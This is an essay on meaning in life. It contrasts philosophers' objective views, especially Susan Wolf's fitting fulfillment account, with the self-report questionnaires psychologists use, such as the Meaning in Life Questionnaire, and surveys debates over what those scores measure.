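# Objective Meaning in Life and the Limits of Self-Report

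## What separates a life that is meaningful from one that feels so?

Meaning in life is a kind of value that a person's life can have to a greater or lesser degree, and it differs from both happiness and moral rightness. Philosophers and psychologists both study it. Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant had views on which purposes make a life matter, but the subject became a distinct field in analytic philosophy only in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026). The psychology of meaning is somewhat older. *The Science of Meaning in Life* (King and Hicks, 2021) dates it from *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), by Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist and Holocaust survivor.

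Psychologists and philosophers often use the phrase "meaning in life" for different things. For the psychologists King and Hicks, it is an experience, a mental state. Most philosophers mean something that a person may lack however strongly she feels she has it, and some think she may have it without feeling that she does. The philosopher Landau (2022) describes the same division in *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* Psychologists largely study the meaning people sense, while philosophers also study the meaning a life has whether or not anyone senses it. So a woman could sincerely give answers that earn the highest score on a psychologist's questionnaire, and a philosopher could still wonder whether her life was meaningful.

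### What the concept covers

In the narrow sense philosophers give the phrase, the meaning *of* life concerns the human species or the universe as a whole, such as whether it exists for a purpose, while meaning *in* life concerns an individual person's life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* treats the distinction as standard, and ordinary judgments seem to need it. Someone who believes that nobody made the universe for any purpose can still think that Nelson Mandela's life had a great deal of meaning. Some religious philosophers used to argue that no life has meaning without God, but few now do. The more usual religious position is that God would add a greater meaning to lives that already have some.

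The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a fair amount of agreement about meaning in life. Most analytic philosophers think it is good for its own sake. Most also think it comes in degrees, so that some years of a life have more meaning than others, and some whole lives have more than other lives. Someone can think that one life has much less meaning than another and still give both people equal moral standing. If people have that standing because of their *capacity* for a meaningful life, morality may even require special help for those whose lives have little meaning.

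Philosophers also broadly agree that meaning is different from happiness. Landau's example is Søren Kierkegaard, whose books changed both existentialist and religious thought, but whose biographers describe him as unhappy, even tortured. Landau suspects that the same traits contributed to both his unhappiness and his achievement, and that a less relentless perfectionist might have been happier but written less of value. In the familiar opposite case, Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device supplies a lifetime of pleasant experiences, but very few philosophers consider it a plausible source of meaning.

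A minority view reduces meaning to well-being, understood more broadly than happiness. Van Gogh is a difficult case for this view because the reception of his paintings after his death seems to have made his life more meaningful, but it is odd to say that it made him better off.

An everyday example shows how meaning differs from moral rightness. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a Halloween costume, so that the butterfly wings will stand out at a good angle. She has no duty to do this, and she doesn't think it is best for the world or for herself, since she badly wants the sleep. She does it out of love, and she thinks that such reasons, which fit neither self-interest nor morality, are central to what makes lives meaningful. This shows only that the claim "cruelty destroys meaning" needs an argument, since the meanings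 of the words don't settle whether it is true. It doesn't prove that a cruel or miserable life can be meaningful.

Philosophers agree less beyond these points. Many suspect that "meaning" names a cluster of overlapping ideas, such as serving higher purposes, deserving esteem, making a noteworthy impact, making sense, and having the shape of a good story. Others look for a single underlying property, such as making a contribution or going beyond one's own limits. A recent group holds that the question is about intelligibility, or whether a life makes sense within some wider frame. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example that is awkward for this view. When someone carries a child out of a burning building, the rescue itself seems to have meaning, not an interpretation of it. Philosophers also disagree about whether animals and infants can have meaning in their lives, and whether a life can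 have negative meaning, which some call anti-meaning. A few reject even the first point of agreement and hold that some of the meaning in a life can be neutral or undesirable.

Shared examples keep the discussion coherent. Nearly everyone accepts love, discovery and art as typical sources of meaning ("the good, the true, and the beautiful", in the old phrase), and Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, as a typical case of its absence.

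### Feeling, report and worth

Felt meaning is the experience of one's life as making sense, having purpose and mattering. King and Hicks find a scholarly consensus in psychology on these three parts. A person's life makes sense to her when she can fit her past, present and imagined future into one whole. It has purpose when she has aims that direct what she does, and it matters when it seems to her to have significance beyond the trivial or momentary.

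According to Kauppinen (2014), in *Meaning and Happiness*, the experience of one's life as meaningful combines feelings about the past, present and future: pride in what one has done, fulfillment in what one is doing, and trust that one's story is heading in the right direction. Recognition from one's peers brings mostly pride, while holding a new baby brings mostly trust in what is to come. In a later chapter, *The Experience of Meaning* (2022), Kauppinen adds that finding one's life intelligible is not enough to feel that it makes sense, which also involves some sense that the story justifies itself. This seems right, since a man may understand perfectly well how he drifted into a dull job and still find it just as pointless.

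Fulfillment is narrower than felt meaning. It is the rewarding experience of being absorbed in what one loves or cares about, and Wolf contrasts it with boredom and alienation, and also with mere pleasure. Riding a roller coaster is pleasurable, but training for a triathlon or campaigning for a candidate may be fulfilling even if it brings a lot of stress and little pleasure.

Kauppinen argues that happiness is a broad emotional condition and that felt meaning is one of its central components. If he is right, it makes little sense to contrast felt meaning with happiness, except as a part with the whole. But he agrees that the meaningfulness of a life is different from its happiness.

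Reported meaning is what a person says about felt meaning, usually as a score on a questionnaire. King and Hicks acknowledge that this assumes people experience, to varying degrees, something they recognize as meaning in their lives, and that they can report on it. Mostly they probably can, but there may be a first gap between report and feeling. Kauppinen holds that a person can have the experience without being able to put it into words, or even without having the concept of meaningfulness, and that her judgments about her life at best reflect the experience and do not constitute it. A farmer who has never asked himself whether his life is meaningful may feel that meaning every morning and be unable to describe it to an interviewer. A new father may give a high score because he thinks new fathers are expected to.

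Worth, the objective component of meaning, is the value of what a person does or is devoted to, and it does not depend only on that person's own attitudes. It does not have to be grand, but Wolf requires that it have a source outside oneself. She points out that requiring a meaningful life to serve something "larger than oneself", as people often do, would rule out a life spent caring for one disabled partner or frail parent, whose value is presumably equal to the carer's own.

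The word "objective" can also make worth sound more metaphysical than it has to be. *Externalism, internalism, and meaningful lives* argues that philosophers in this debate have conflated two distinctions, whether a life's meaning depends on things inside or outside the person, and whether that question has an absolute answer or only a relative one. Worth, as defined here, commits us only to dependence on something outside the person. One can doubt that basketball would have any value in a universe without people and still hold that its value does not depend on whether any one player likes it.

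How meaningful a life feels can also differ from how much worth it has. Kauppinen imagines someone who spends his life filling in timesheets that will be shredded before anyone reads them. He may enjoy the work and believe in it, but on Kauppinen's view his life will still have very little meaning, because people can be mistaken about how meaningful their lives are. In support, Kauppinen observes that someone who hopes for a more meaningful life usually hopes to do something different, not to feel differently about what she already does. I added "usually" because people do sometimes look for a change of attitude instead. The observation will not persuade those who think only attitudes matter.

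Better questionnaires could bring people's reports closer to what they feel, but they couldn't show whether a life that feels meaningful is meaningful. A perfect measure of felt meaning would correctly give the timesheet clerk a high score, but that score wouldn't settle whether his life was meaningful.

### Four lives

There are four kinds of case, depending on whether something feels meaningful and whether it has worth. Most of the examples below are Wolf's, but the sitcoms come from the Internet Encyclopedia.

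| | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Felt as meaningful | A woman cares for an ailing friend and gives herself to it wholeheartedly | A man does crossword puzzles from morning to night and loves it |
| Not felt as meaningful | An assembly-line worker makes something people need and takes no pride in it | A man spends his days on the couch with sitcom re-runs, bored |

Hardly anyone argues about the friend or the sitcoms. The crossword lover and the assembly-line worker are the disputed cases, since in each of them feeling and worth point in opposite directions. (Readers who think well of crosswords may substitute another of Wolf's characters, a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*.)

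Landau gives more serious examples of both. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis insisted that obstetricians wash their hands between surgeries. His insistence led to millions of saved lives, but his profession ostracized him, and he had a breakdown and ended up in a mental asylum. If he felt that his life was meaningless, many philosophers would still call it meaningful, so he would belong with the assembly-line worker. The crossword lover's category also includes a cult member who finds a strong sense of meaning in working to enlarge his dishonest guru's collection of Rolls-Royces, and a young man who volunteers for the SS and feels that his life finally has a point. This category is too broad, because an idle life and a murderous one fail in different ways.

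The table also uses sharp categories for matters of degree. Most people feel that their lives are fairly meaningful and do fairly worthwhile things. The extreme cases in the table's corners are useful mainly because theories disagree about them.

### Three families of theory

Subjectivism is the view that a person's own attitudes, such as caring about something or achieving goals she has chosen, are enough to make her life meaningful. A subjectivist therefore counts the crossword lover's days as meaningful but not the worker's shifts, provided the worker really doesn't care about the shifts or what they bring him.

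A hybrid theory says a life is meaningful only if the person has a suitable attitude toward something of worth. In Wolf's words, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness." Neither disputed case qualifies, because the crossword lover is drawn to something that lacks worth, and the worker does worthwhile work without being drawn to it.

According to pure objectivism, worth alone makes a life meaningful, whatever the person feels about it. On this view, the worker's life has meaning and the crossword lover's has none. A subjectivist would judge both lives the opposite way.

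Subjectivism dominated in the middle of the twentieth century and lost ground in its last quarter, as philosophers grew more willing to defend objective value. Most objectivists now give attitudes some part in meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, relatively few are pure objectivists, and these are chiefly consequentialists, who judge a life by the good it brings about. Kauppinen agrees with the pure objectivists that whether a person actually finds her life meaningful makes no difference to whether it is.

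The attitudes in these theories can differ from felt meaning. A depressed doctor may care deeply about her patients and achieve her goals, yet feel no meaning in any of it. A subjectivist who counts caring or achievement will say her life is meaningful, while one who counts only fulfillment will say it is not. Hybrid theorists must also choose which attitudes count, because someone can judge a project important, care about it or be satisfied by it without doing the other two.

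Another position, between the hybrid theory and pure objectivism, holds that feeling adds to meaning but isn't necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a Mother Teresa who is bored by her charity work and alienated from it. On this view, her life has some meaning because the work is worthwhile, and it would have more if she took pride in the work or identified with it. The assembly-line worker's life would then have some meaning too, but the crossword lover's would still have none, because there is nothing worthwhile for his feeling to add to.

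## What do meaning questionnaires measure?

Psychologists have measured meaning by questionnaire since the 1960s. Over the past two decades, many have used the ten statements in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (2006), by Steger, Frazier and colleagues. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("absolutely untrue") to 7 ("absolutely true"), with 4 meaning "can't say true or false".

Five of the statements concern the presence of meaning, or how far the respondent feels that her life already has it. They include "I understand my life's meaning" and "I have discovered a satisfying life purpose". The other five concern the search for meaning, as in "I am seeking a purpose or mission for my life". One of the presence statements, "My life has no clear purpose", runs in the opposite direction, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 8. If x₁ is the answer to the first statement, x₂ the answer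 to the second, and so on, then

Presence = x₁ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + (8 − x₉)

Search = x₂ + x₃ + x₇ + x₈ + x₁₀

Each total runs from 5 to 35, with a midpoint of 20. The scorer keeps the two totals apart because a person can have a purpose and still be looking for more. Steger and colleagues give Gandhi as one example. Psychologists who write about "meaning in life scores" usually mean the presence total, which is also the one that matters here.

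The instructions for Steger and colleagues' questionnaire describe the items as "very subjective questions" with "no right or wrong answers". Many questionnaires include similar reassurance, so this wording alone doesn't imply a theory of meaning, but it does fit the design. Steger and colleagues wanted respondents to apply their own criteria for meaning. Critics had complained that an older test built in particular values, such as excitement and responsibility, so that a person who didn't care for excitement would score lower for that reason alone.

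An objectivist will say that "I understand my life's meaning" has a right answer, and that the man who does crosswords from morning to night may get it wrong. He is much less likely to be wrong about whether he *seems* to himself to understand it, and his answer is good evidence of that. Suppose he marks 6 for four of the presence statements and 2 for the reversed one, for a total of 30. The woman who cares for her ailing friend also scores 30 if she gives the same answers, because the questionnaire doesn't record how either of them spends the day. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "leaves open the question of what participants are considering" when they answer.

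Questionnaires also make people answer even if they have never thought about whether life has meaning. In *Reflections on the Scientific Study of Meaning in Life*, Schlegel and Hicks (2016) point out that people often tell researchers they have never considered the question, and suspect that these people's answers differ in kind from those of people who have.

### The three validation studies

Steger and colleagues began with 83 statements. Two of the researchers and two research assistants judged these for clarity and relevance and kept 44, which 151 psychology undergraduates then answered. A factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, found two main clusters, presence and search. After testing a second sample of 154 students, the researchers had cut the list to ten. They reported reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) of .86 for presence and .87 for search. Alpha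 is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement in a set also tend to agree with the rest. In the second study, 400 more students answered the ten statements, and the same two clusters appeared with similar reliabilities.

In the third study, seventy students from a university and a community college in Minneapolis filled in the questionnaire twice, a month apart, and each recruited at least three friends or relatives to fill it in about them. The students' own presence scores from the two occasions correlated at .70. Their scores correlated with the informants' ratings at .28 the first time and .39 the second. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the two kinds of rating have in common, about 8 and 15 percent. This agreement is modest, and the sample was small. Fewer than half of the 149 students who started the study completed everything.

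A high alpha indicates that the statements measure something in common, but statements about astrology could have a high alpha too. The correlation over a month suggests that people aren't answering on a whim, although experimenters can shift the scores, as a later section describes.

Steger and colleagues asked the informants to answer as they thought the student would answer about herself, not to judge how meaningful her life was. The agreement therefore shows that friends can predict a person's reported meaning a little better than chance, which is some reason to think that the score reflects more than a habit of ticking high numbers. It can't show that the person is right about how meaningful her life is. If three friends of the cult member whose guru collects Rolls-Royces all correctly predicted that he would give his life top marks, the agreement would be perfect, but it wouldn't be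 evidence that his life is meaningful.

Even as a test of felt meaning, the third study had a mixed result. In the first session, students' presence scores correlated at .41 with their life satisfaction and at .37 with both their self-esteem and their optimism, but only at .28 with informants' ratings of their presence. Some of this difference probably arises because each student filled in all the forms about herself, and a person who thinks well of herself may give high ratings on every one.

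The result most relevant to worth came from the first study and gets little attention. Students ranked ten kinds of value, including power, pleasure, achievement and benevolence. Their presence scores barely correlated with the rankings (.04 for power and .06 for benevolence). A student who put power first was about as likely to report a meaningful life as one who put benevolence first. Steger and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted a "value-free" scale. The result doesn't prove that reported meaning is unrelated to worth, since students may not live by the values they rank highly. But it would be odd to fault the questionnaire for failing to detect worth when its makers tried to keep such judgments out of it.

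### Frankl and the tests he inspired

The complaint about values concerned an older test, the Purpose in Life test, which James Crumbaugh and Leonard Maholick based on Frankl's ideas and published in 1964. Each of its twenty items has its own pair of extremes. "In life, I have" runs from "no goals or desires" to "very clear goals", and another item runs from "prefer never to have been born" to "live nine more lives just like this one". One item asks about thoughts of suicide. Answers to such questions depend heavily on mood, and earlier researchers had found correlations of .78 between the test and positive feelings. In Steger and colleagues' third study, the test's correlations with life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism averaged .70, compared with .44 for their own presence scale.

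However, informants' ratings agreed more closely with the students' own on the older test (.43 on average, against .34 for the presence scale). Perhaps this is because friends can more easily see whether someone is cheerful than whether she has a sense of purpose.

Frankl would have wanted more from a test than either of these offers. In *Man's Search for Meaning*, he held that we discover meaning in the world rather than invent it. If so, a person can think she has found it and be mistaken. According to Schlegel and Hicks, Frankl and others argued that people who have taken LSD may report more meaning for a while, but that what they experience is illusory. Someone could fill in the Purpose in Life test during such an experience and get an excellent score, because the test, though inspired by Frankl, can't distinguish real meaning from illusory meaning, which is the distinction he most wanted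 to make.

Steger and colleagues cite Frankl in support of the view that each person constructs their own meaning. Frankl believed that meaning varies from person to person and from one situation to another, but it doesn't follow that people make it up. He compared it to chess, where the best move depends on the position and a player can still fail to see it.

Newer instruments don't test for such failures either, and mostly divide felt meaning into more parts. None of the five presence statements is about whether one's life matters, although mattering is one of the three parts of felt meaning. Martela and colleagues (2023) report that scholars have called for measures that fit the three-part theory better. The Multidimensional Existential Meaning Scale, which Login George and Crystal Park published in 2017, gives separate scores for comprehension, purpose and mattering. It could distinguish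 a person who has clear aims but feels insignificant from one who feels important to her family but has no clear aims. The presence scale might give both the same total.

Official surveys of well-being have room for fewer questions. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics uses a single one, asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. This wording is closer to worth than anything in the longer questionnaires, but the answers still report what people feel. The clerk who believes in his timesheets can sincerely answer 10, even though they will soon be shredded.

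### Felt meaning as a part of happiness

Steger and colleagues treated overlap with mood as contamination. They were surely right about some of the old items, since a person can "feel really good" about her life for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. But if felt meaning is part of happiness, as Kauppinen argues, we should expect some overlap even in a perfect questionnaire.

Kauppinen's argument starts from the view that happiness consists mainly in having positive moods, emotions and pleasures and lacking negative ones. He doesn't think it is a surplus of pleasure over pain, because many small pleasures leave us no happier. He also doesn't think it is satisfaction with one's life, because someone absorbed in her work may be happy without ever having compared her life with a standard, and making the comparison might leave her less happy. In his view, each feeling counts to the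 degree that it shapes a person's perspective, which includes what she notices, what she is moved to do, what she weighs when she decides and what else she feels. The pride, fulfillment and trust that he finds in felt meaning, perhaps along with a general mood of optimism, are positive feelings that shape a person's perspective a great deal, so they are part of her happiness.

If felt meaning is part of happiness, psychologists' finding that people with more felt meaning are happier is partly to be expected, just as we expect people with longer legs to be taller. Removing everything that varies with happiness from a questionnaire would also be a mistake, because it would remove some of what measures felt meaning. Kauppinen recommends that studies of happiness include measures of felt meaning.

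A psychologist who defines happiness as pleasure or satisfaction can resist the conclusion, so the argument depends on those definitions being wrong. It also allows for people who feel plenty of meaning but are still unhappy, such as a campaigner who is proud of her work but exhausted and frightened most of the time. Kauppinen also suggests that people who speak of a sense of purpose may sometimes be referring only to the optimistic mood, which ought to worry anyone who uses these scores.

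### "Life is pretty meaningful"

The largest dispute about the questionnaires began when psychologists used them to judge how meaningful human life is. Heintzelman and King (2014), in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful*, noticed that their colleagues described meaning both as necessary for survival and as rare. They argued that it couldn't be both, because humans would have died out. They collected averages from surveys and published research to find out how common meaning is.

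In a 2007 Gallup poll of 132 countries, an average of 91 percent of respondents said their lives had an important purpose or meaning. In "Life Is Pretty Meaningful," Heintzelman and King gathered 122 averages for the presence scale, covering 27,635 people, and the overall average was 4.56 on the seven-point scale. The overall average for the Purpose in Life test was 5.14, from 8,069 people. Even samples of people facing illness, bereavement or other hardships averaged 4.80 on the presence scale.

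"Pretty meaningful" is a generous description of 4.56. On the original form, 4 means "can't say true or false" and 5 means "somewhat true", so the average is about halfway between them. Heintzelman and King also report that this average is a full standard deviation above the midpoint. For this kind of test, that distance is t divided by the square root of the number of people, and their t of 83.87 gives only about half a standard deviation. The Gallup result is better evidence that reported meaning is common, but a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much meaning people have.

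Jeffery and Shackelford (2015), in *Life Seems Pretty Meaningful*, had a more basic objection. They proposed calling what psychologists measure "X". X is common and goes along with good moods and good relationships, and its abundance is welcome news. But they couldn't see whom Heintzelman and King were trying to convince, because hardly anyone denies that X exists. They argued that the announcement sounds exciting only if readers confuse X with the meaning that philosophers have argued about. For example, Heintzelman and King had treated psychotherapist Irvin Yalom's claim that meaninglessness is a given of human existence as a prediction that people's scores would be low. According to Jeffery and Shackelford, Yalom meant that life has no intrinsic meaning and that healthy people find ways to ascribe some to it, which is compatible with high scores.

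Heintzelman and King partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that they might have to conclude only that most people *rate* their lives as pretty meaningful. But they also say that meaning in life is "by definition, a subjective state", so asking people may be the best way to measure it. This is fine as a decision about how psychologists will use the phrase, but a definition can't show that the other thing people call meaning doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

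Heintzelman and King also asked whether all these respondents might be fooling themselves. If human life has no inherent meaning, as existentialists think, then every high score reflects an illusion. Heintzelman and King left it to others to decide whether anyone should dispel it. This leaves out the possibility, which most hybrid theorists and objectivists take seriously, that some of the people who say their lives have meaning are right and others are wrong.

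Jeffery and Shackelford pass over it too. They assert that most scholars consider intrinsic meaning incoherent and think meaning exists only where observers ascribe it. This is doubtful as an account of philosophers' views, since subjectivism has lost much support since the 1970s. They also take intrinsic meaning to be something like the essential reason a life exists, but a life could have worth without such a reason. These problems don't undermine their main objection, which requires only that X and the philosophers' subject be different things.

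Fowers and Lefevor (2015) also objected, in *The Inescapability of Intersubjectivity in Meaning*, that a subjective theory is only one approach to meaning and that an adequate theory must include what people share. Heintzelman and King replied in the same issue with *Self-reports of meaning in life matter* (2015). Jeffery and Shackelford had never denied that self-reports matter; they had called the study of perceived meaning "interesting and fruitful".

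Schlegel and Hicks, who have both published research with King, conceded more the following year. They called the difference between subjective and objective meaning perhaps the most important open question in their field, and acknowledged that self-reports alone give an incomplete understanding of meaning. Among other remedies, they suggested that a researcher studying Joe's life could ask his roommate how meaningful it is. The roommate could then disagree with Joe, which Steger and colleagues' informants had no chance to do.

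## Why does Wolf require both fulfillment and worth?

Joe's roommate can disagree with Joe about whether Joe's life is meaningful only if the roommate has some standard besides Joe's feelings. Wolf's standard, which she calls the fitting fulfillment view, still takes those feelings into account. On this view, meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and engages with it in a positive way.

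"Love" here covers being gripped, excited or deeply interested, and its object can be a person, an activity or an ideal. An object is "worthy of love" if it has worth. Positive engagement means acting on that love, for example by creating, protecting, promoting or honoring its object. A man who admires human rights campaigners without doing anything for their cause loves something worthy, but on Wolf's view his admiration isn't enough for a meaningful life.

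The love has to be for the thing itself, not for the meaning it brings. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, one of four commentators in the 2010 book of Wolf's lectures, points out that people who act for the love of art act for the sake of art. She says that a man who helped his wife because loving her helps make his life meaningful would have one thought too many. Wolf agrees, and had herself warned that people who want meaningful lives must not focus too much on having them.

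### Two pieces of advice

Wolf borrows a method from Aristotle, who began with what most people or the wise already believe and looked for a view that would explain and reconcile those beliefs. She begins with two familiar pieces of advice, "find your passion" and "get involved in something larger than yourself". The first fits how people complain about their own lives, since someone who says his life lacks meaning is usually saying that it feels empty. The second fits how people judge the lives of others. They might name Gandhi, Einstein or Cézanne as examples of meaningful lives because of what these men did, without considering how the men felt.

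The simplest way to combine the advice is what Wolf calls the bipartite view, on which a life is meaningful if the person finds it fulfilling and it also contributes to, or connects positively with, something whose value has its source outside her. Wolf rejects this view, although it sounds much like her own.

Wolf gives the example of a man who loves smoking marijuana and does it all day. Without his knowing it, the smoke drifts next door and eases the pain of a neighbor with AIDS. If the man doesn't care about this benefit, Wolf thinks it gives us no more reason to call his life meaningful. She says the same of a Sisyphus whose stone happens to scare away vultures. She uses the smoker's case to show that a contribution does little for a person's life if he has no interest in it. But the case also counts against the bipartite view as a whole, because the smoker meets both conditions by being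 fulfilled and contributing to something valuable.

Wolf also thinks it would be puzzling if a single kind of value depended on two unrelated conditions. This is less convincing, since a good vacation may depend on both decent weather and not having a toothache. The example of the smoker is a better argument, because what he loves and what has worth are different things, and Wolf requires them to be the same. She also requires the person to love it at least partly because he sees that it is good. Partridge (2020) explains in *Affinity, Worth, and Fecundity* that the fulfillment has to consist partly in a judgment that its source is worthwhile. The woman who cares wholeheartedly for her ailing friend meets this requirement, because she is absorbed in something that matters and knows that it does.

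### Sisyphus Fulfilled

Sisyphus's task is boring, difficult and futile. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and inject a substance into his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. He can now do what he loves most forever. Taylor thinks the injection turns a wretched existence into a very good one, but Wolf, who calls the transformed man Sisyphus Fulfilled, doubts it.

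Wolf chose a myth partly because we are uncomfortable making negative judgments about the lives of people who resemble our neighbors. The injection cures Sisyphus's boredom, but the stone still rolls back down and nothing comes of his efforts. He would presumably score the full 35 on the presence scale. Many people will still not envy him, and since his life already feels as good to him as it can, whatever they think he lacks can't be part of his experience.

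Wolf then suggests something stronger, that the injection may have made him worse off. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. To find an activity fulfilling, a person must see it as good or worthwhile in some way that doesn't depend on her enjoying it.
2. Sisyphus's stone-rolling isn't good or worthwhile in any such way.
3. So if Sisyphus finds it fulfilling, either the substance has deluded him into seeing something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it has dulled his intelligence and imagination so that he no longer notices how futile the task is or compares it with better ones.
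4. It is bad for a person to have delusions or reduced powers of mind, however pleasant they are.
5. So Sisyphus is now worse off in at least one respect.

Wolf thinks delusion is the more plausible explanation because fulfillment has what she calls a cognitive component, the requirement in the first premise. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can be intensely pleasurable, but we wouldn't naturally call it fulfilling, because someone can enjoy a peach without thinking she is doing anything worthwhile.

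Wolf doesn't claim that enjoying his task makes Sisyphus worse off overall. Since he has to roll the stone anyway, some people will think it better that he enjoys it. Those who agree with John Stuart Mill that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig may think the opposite. Both groups can agree that not being Sisyphus would be better than either.

A defender of Taylor could reply that Sisyphus sees stone-rolling exactly as it is and loves it anyway, as someone might love whittling sticks that he will later burn. Wolf would have to say that this Sisyphus is enjoying himself without being fulfilled. That may be a fair use of "fulfilled", but this Sisyphus is neither deluded nor unintelligent, so Wolf no longer has her reason for thinking the injection harmed him.

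Taylor could also reply that if nothing has worth apart from what people want, Sisyphus makes no mistake in thinking well of stone-rolling. The charge that Sisyphus is deluded therefore assumes that such worth exists and can't help to prove it. The example is more useful for readers who already feel that Sisyphus lacks something, because Wolf can explain what he lacks.

### Wanting more than the feeling

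Wolf appeals to human psychology to explain why people want worth as well as fulfillment. People can look at themselves from the outside, a capacity the philosopher Thomas Nagel has emphasized, and they want to think well of themselves. So they naturally want their lives to look good from the outside too. They also want not to be alone. The thought that their lives will vanish without a trace leads some people to despair, and it may comfort them to be doing something that others could understand and value.

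The others don't have to be present, or even alive yet. A lonely inventor may keep going because she thinks her work is good and that someone will eventually see this. Some people have all the admiration they want and still don't think their lives are meaningful.

Wolf argues that the interest in a meaningful life is an interest in one's life being a certain way, so a person can't satisfy it just by thinking or feeling that it is satisfied. This is her reply to someone who accepts all of the above but says that people are comforted only by the *belief* that their lives have worth, so the belief is all they need. She compares the interest in meaning with the interest in not being alone. Suppose a man in solitary confinement hallucinates a cellmate. He may feel less lonely, but he is still alone, and if he wanted company, he hasn't got it. Likewise, a woman who wants to spend her life on something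 worthwhile doesn't get that just by becoming convinced she has.

This seems right about what most people want. A researcher who had failed to cure a disease would hardly think she could get what she wanted from a pill that only made her certain she had succeeded. But the comparison doesn't show that people can have what they want. Everyone knows what it would take for the prisoner to have company, while philosophers disagree about what it takes for a project to have worth, or whether anything could. Wolf accepts that if the relevant kind of objective value doesn't exist, meaning as she understands it is impossible.

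Wolf also considers the suspicion that only comfortable and unusually reflective people care whether what they do has worth. Someone struggling to feed a family may have no time for the question, and someone whose life is going well may never think to ask it. Neither fact shows that worth is irrelevant to them. A harder case is a person who has thought it over and honestly wouldn't mind learning that his life's project was worthless, provided he stayed absorbed in it. Wolf claims only that the interest in worth is pervasive, not universal. Her account of that interest explains why others would think he was missing something, but it doesn't give him a reason to want his project to have worth.

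### The goldfish and the novel

Wolf's theory has difficulty with two of her own characters, a woman whose world revolves around her pet goldfish and a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand. If meaning required only an object with some value outside oneself, both would seem to qualify, because a goldfish's comfort is perhaps worth something, and so is another copy of a great novel.

Wolf concedes this and responds with a rough proportionality condition. The object must be valuable enough to merit the time, energy and investment a person gives it, especially given what else she could be doing. There is nothing wrong with keeping a goldfish or solving an occasional Sudoku, but neither is valuable enough to build a life around.

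So we can't judge a pursuit by its object alone. Wolf mentions that *War and Peace* is easily available in libraries and bookstores. In the Soviet Union, people typed out banned novels with carbon paper, at some risk to themselves. Copying those novels may have been just as dull as copying *War and Peace*, but the copies were worth far more because readers had few other ways to get the books.

Wolf leaves the condition vague. She doesn't say how much worth a project needs to justify the hours spent on it, and she doesn't want her theory used to rank lives. It is also unclear whose alternatives matter. Arpaly describes a child with an intellectual disability who lives in an institution and becomes fascinated by goldfish after seeing them on television. With help and immense effort, he learns to keep one. He is proud of this, and other children come to see the fish. Arpaly thinks the goldfish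 can give his life meaning, though it couldn't do this for most adults, and that we can explain the difference without mentioning objective value. Proportionality suggests another explanation, which is that the boy has fewer projects within reach, so his devotion to this one isn't excessive.

### Could anyone find a worthless life fulfilling?

Arpaly and another commentator, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, doubt that Wolf needs the worth requirement. They agree that a life centered on a goldfish is a poor one for most adults, but think this is because it wouldn't fulfill them. According to Arpaly, no normal adult gets full satisfaction from keeping a goldfish. People who say that a pet is all they need are often wrong about ordinary facts, such as whether the cat understands them. Others may be too depressed to remember what fulfillment feels like.

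Haidt appeals to what psychologists call vital engagement, in which a person is absorbed in an activity, finds it significant, and gradually builds up knowledge and friendships around it. His example is a shy student who began riding horses as a child. She studied their history, chose her university for its riding team, and made most of her close friends through riding. Haidt says that lawn-mower racing and flagpole-sitting don't lend themselves to vital engagement. If he and Arpaly are right, a theory that required only fulfillment would pick out much the same lives as meaningful that Wolf's does, and it would need no theory of value.

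*Fulfillment and Fitting Fulfillment* (2016) also questions whether a "radically subjective fulfillment" is possible, although it accepts Wolf's claim that meaning involves an objective standard.

These doubts are easier to assess if we separate *perceived* worth from *actual* worth. Wolf thinks that fulfillment without perceived worth is impossible, or nearly so, because of fulfillment's cognitive component. But people can be wrong about worth, so fulfillment without actual worth is still possible. Wolf describes a lawyer fresh out of law school who ardently defends an unscrupulous corporation and sees this as a noble expression of justice. His work may be difficult and absorbing, his colleagues may admire him, and he may make good friends at the firm. He could have everything that Arpaly and Haidt ask for and still be wrong about whether his work is worthwhile. The requirement of worth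 therefore adds something to the requirement of fulfillment, at least for anyone who thinks that his mistake matters to the meaning of his life.

Wolf replies that Arpaly and Haidt seem to treat fulfillment as having real human needs met, not merely as a feeling. A man whose wife only pretended to love him wouldn't have his need for love met, however he felt. Wolf respects this view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, but she asks what is so good about fulfilling one's nature, since a person's nature might be belligerent. And if someone did something wonderful that had nothing to do with her nature, that should presumably count too.

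Haidt also worries that a theory of objective value might one day be used to condemn his student's love of horses. Wolf replies that riders would be no more harmed than philosophers are by asking whether what they spend their lives on is worthwhile.

### What makes something objectively attractive?

Wolf admits that she has no account of objective value that satisfies her. In *Fitting Fulfilment*, Hiekel (2018) finds four requirements in Wolf's remarks. The value must be independent of the person and ground her fulfillment, and she must be able both to recognize it and to be wrong about it. Hiekel thinks this leaves a gap, and that "objective" brings in more metaphysics than the theory needs. She proposes that meaning arises when subjective attraction meets *rational* attractiveness. A project gives a person's life meaning to the extent that she has a favorable attitude toward it and that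 attitude is rational, meaning roughly that she could justify it by reasons acceptable to anyone.

An advantage of this view is that people already argue about whether their attitudes are reasonable, and don't need a theory of what value is to do so. But Sisyphus is a problem for this view as well. He has an excellent reason to love stone-rolling, because otherwise he faces an eternity of misery, and anyone could accept that reason. Hiekel could reply that the reasons have to concern the stone-rolling itself, not the benefits of loving it. That seems right, but we would then need to know which features of an activity provide such reasons, which is very close to asking what gives the activity worth.

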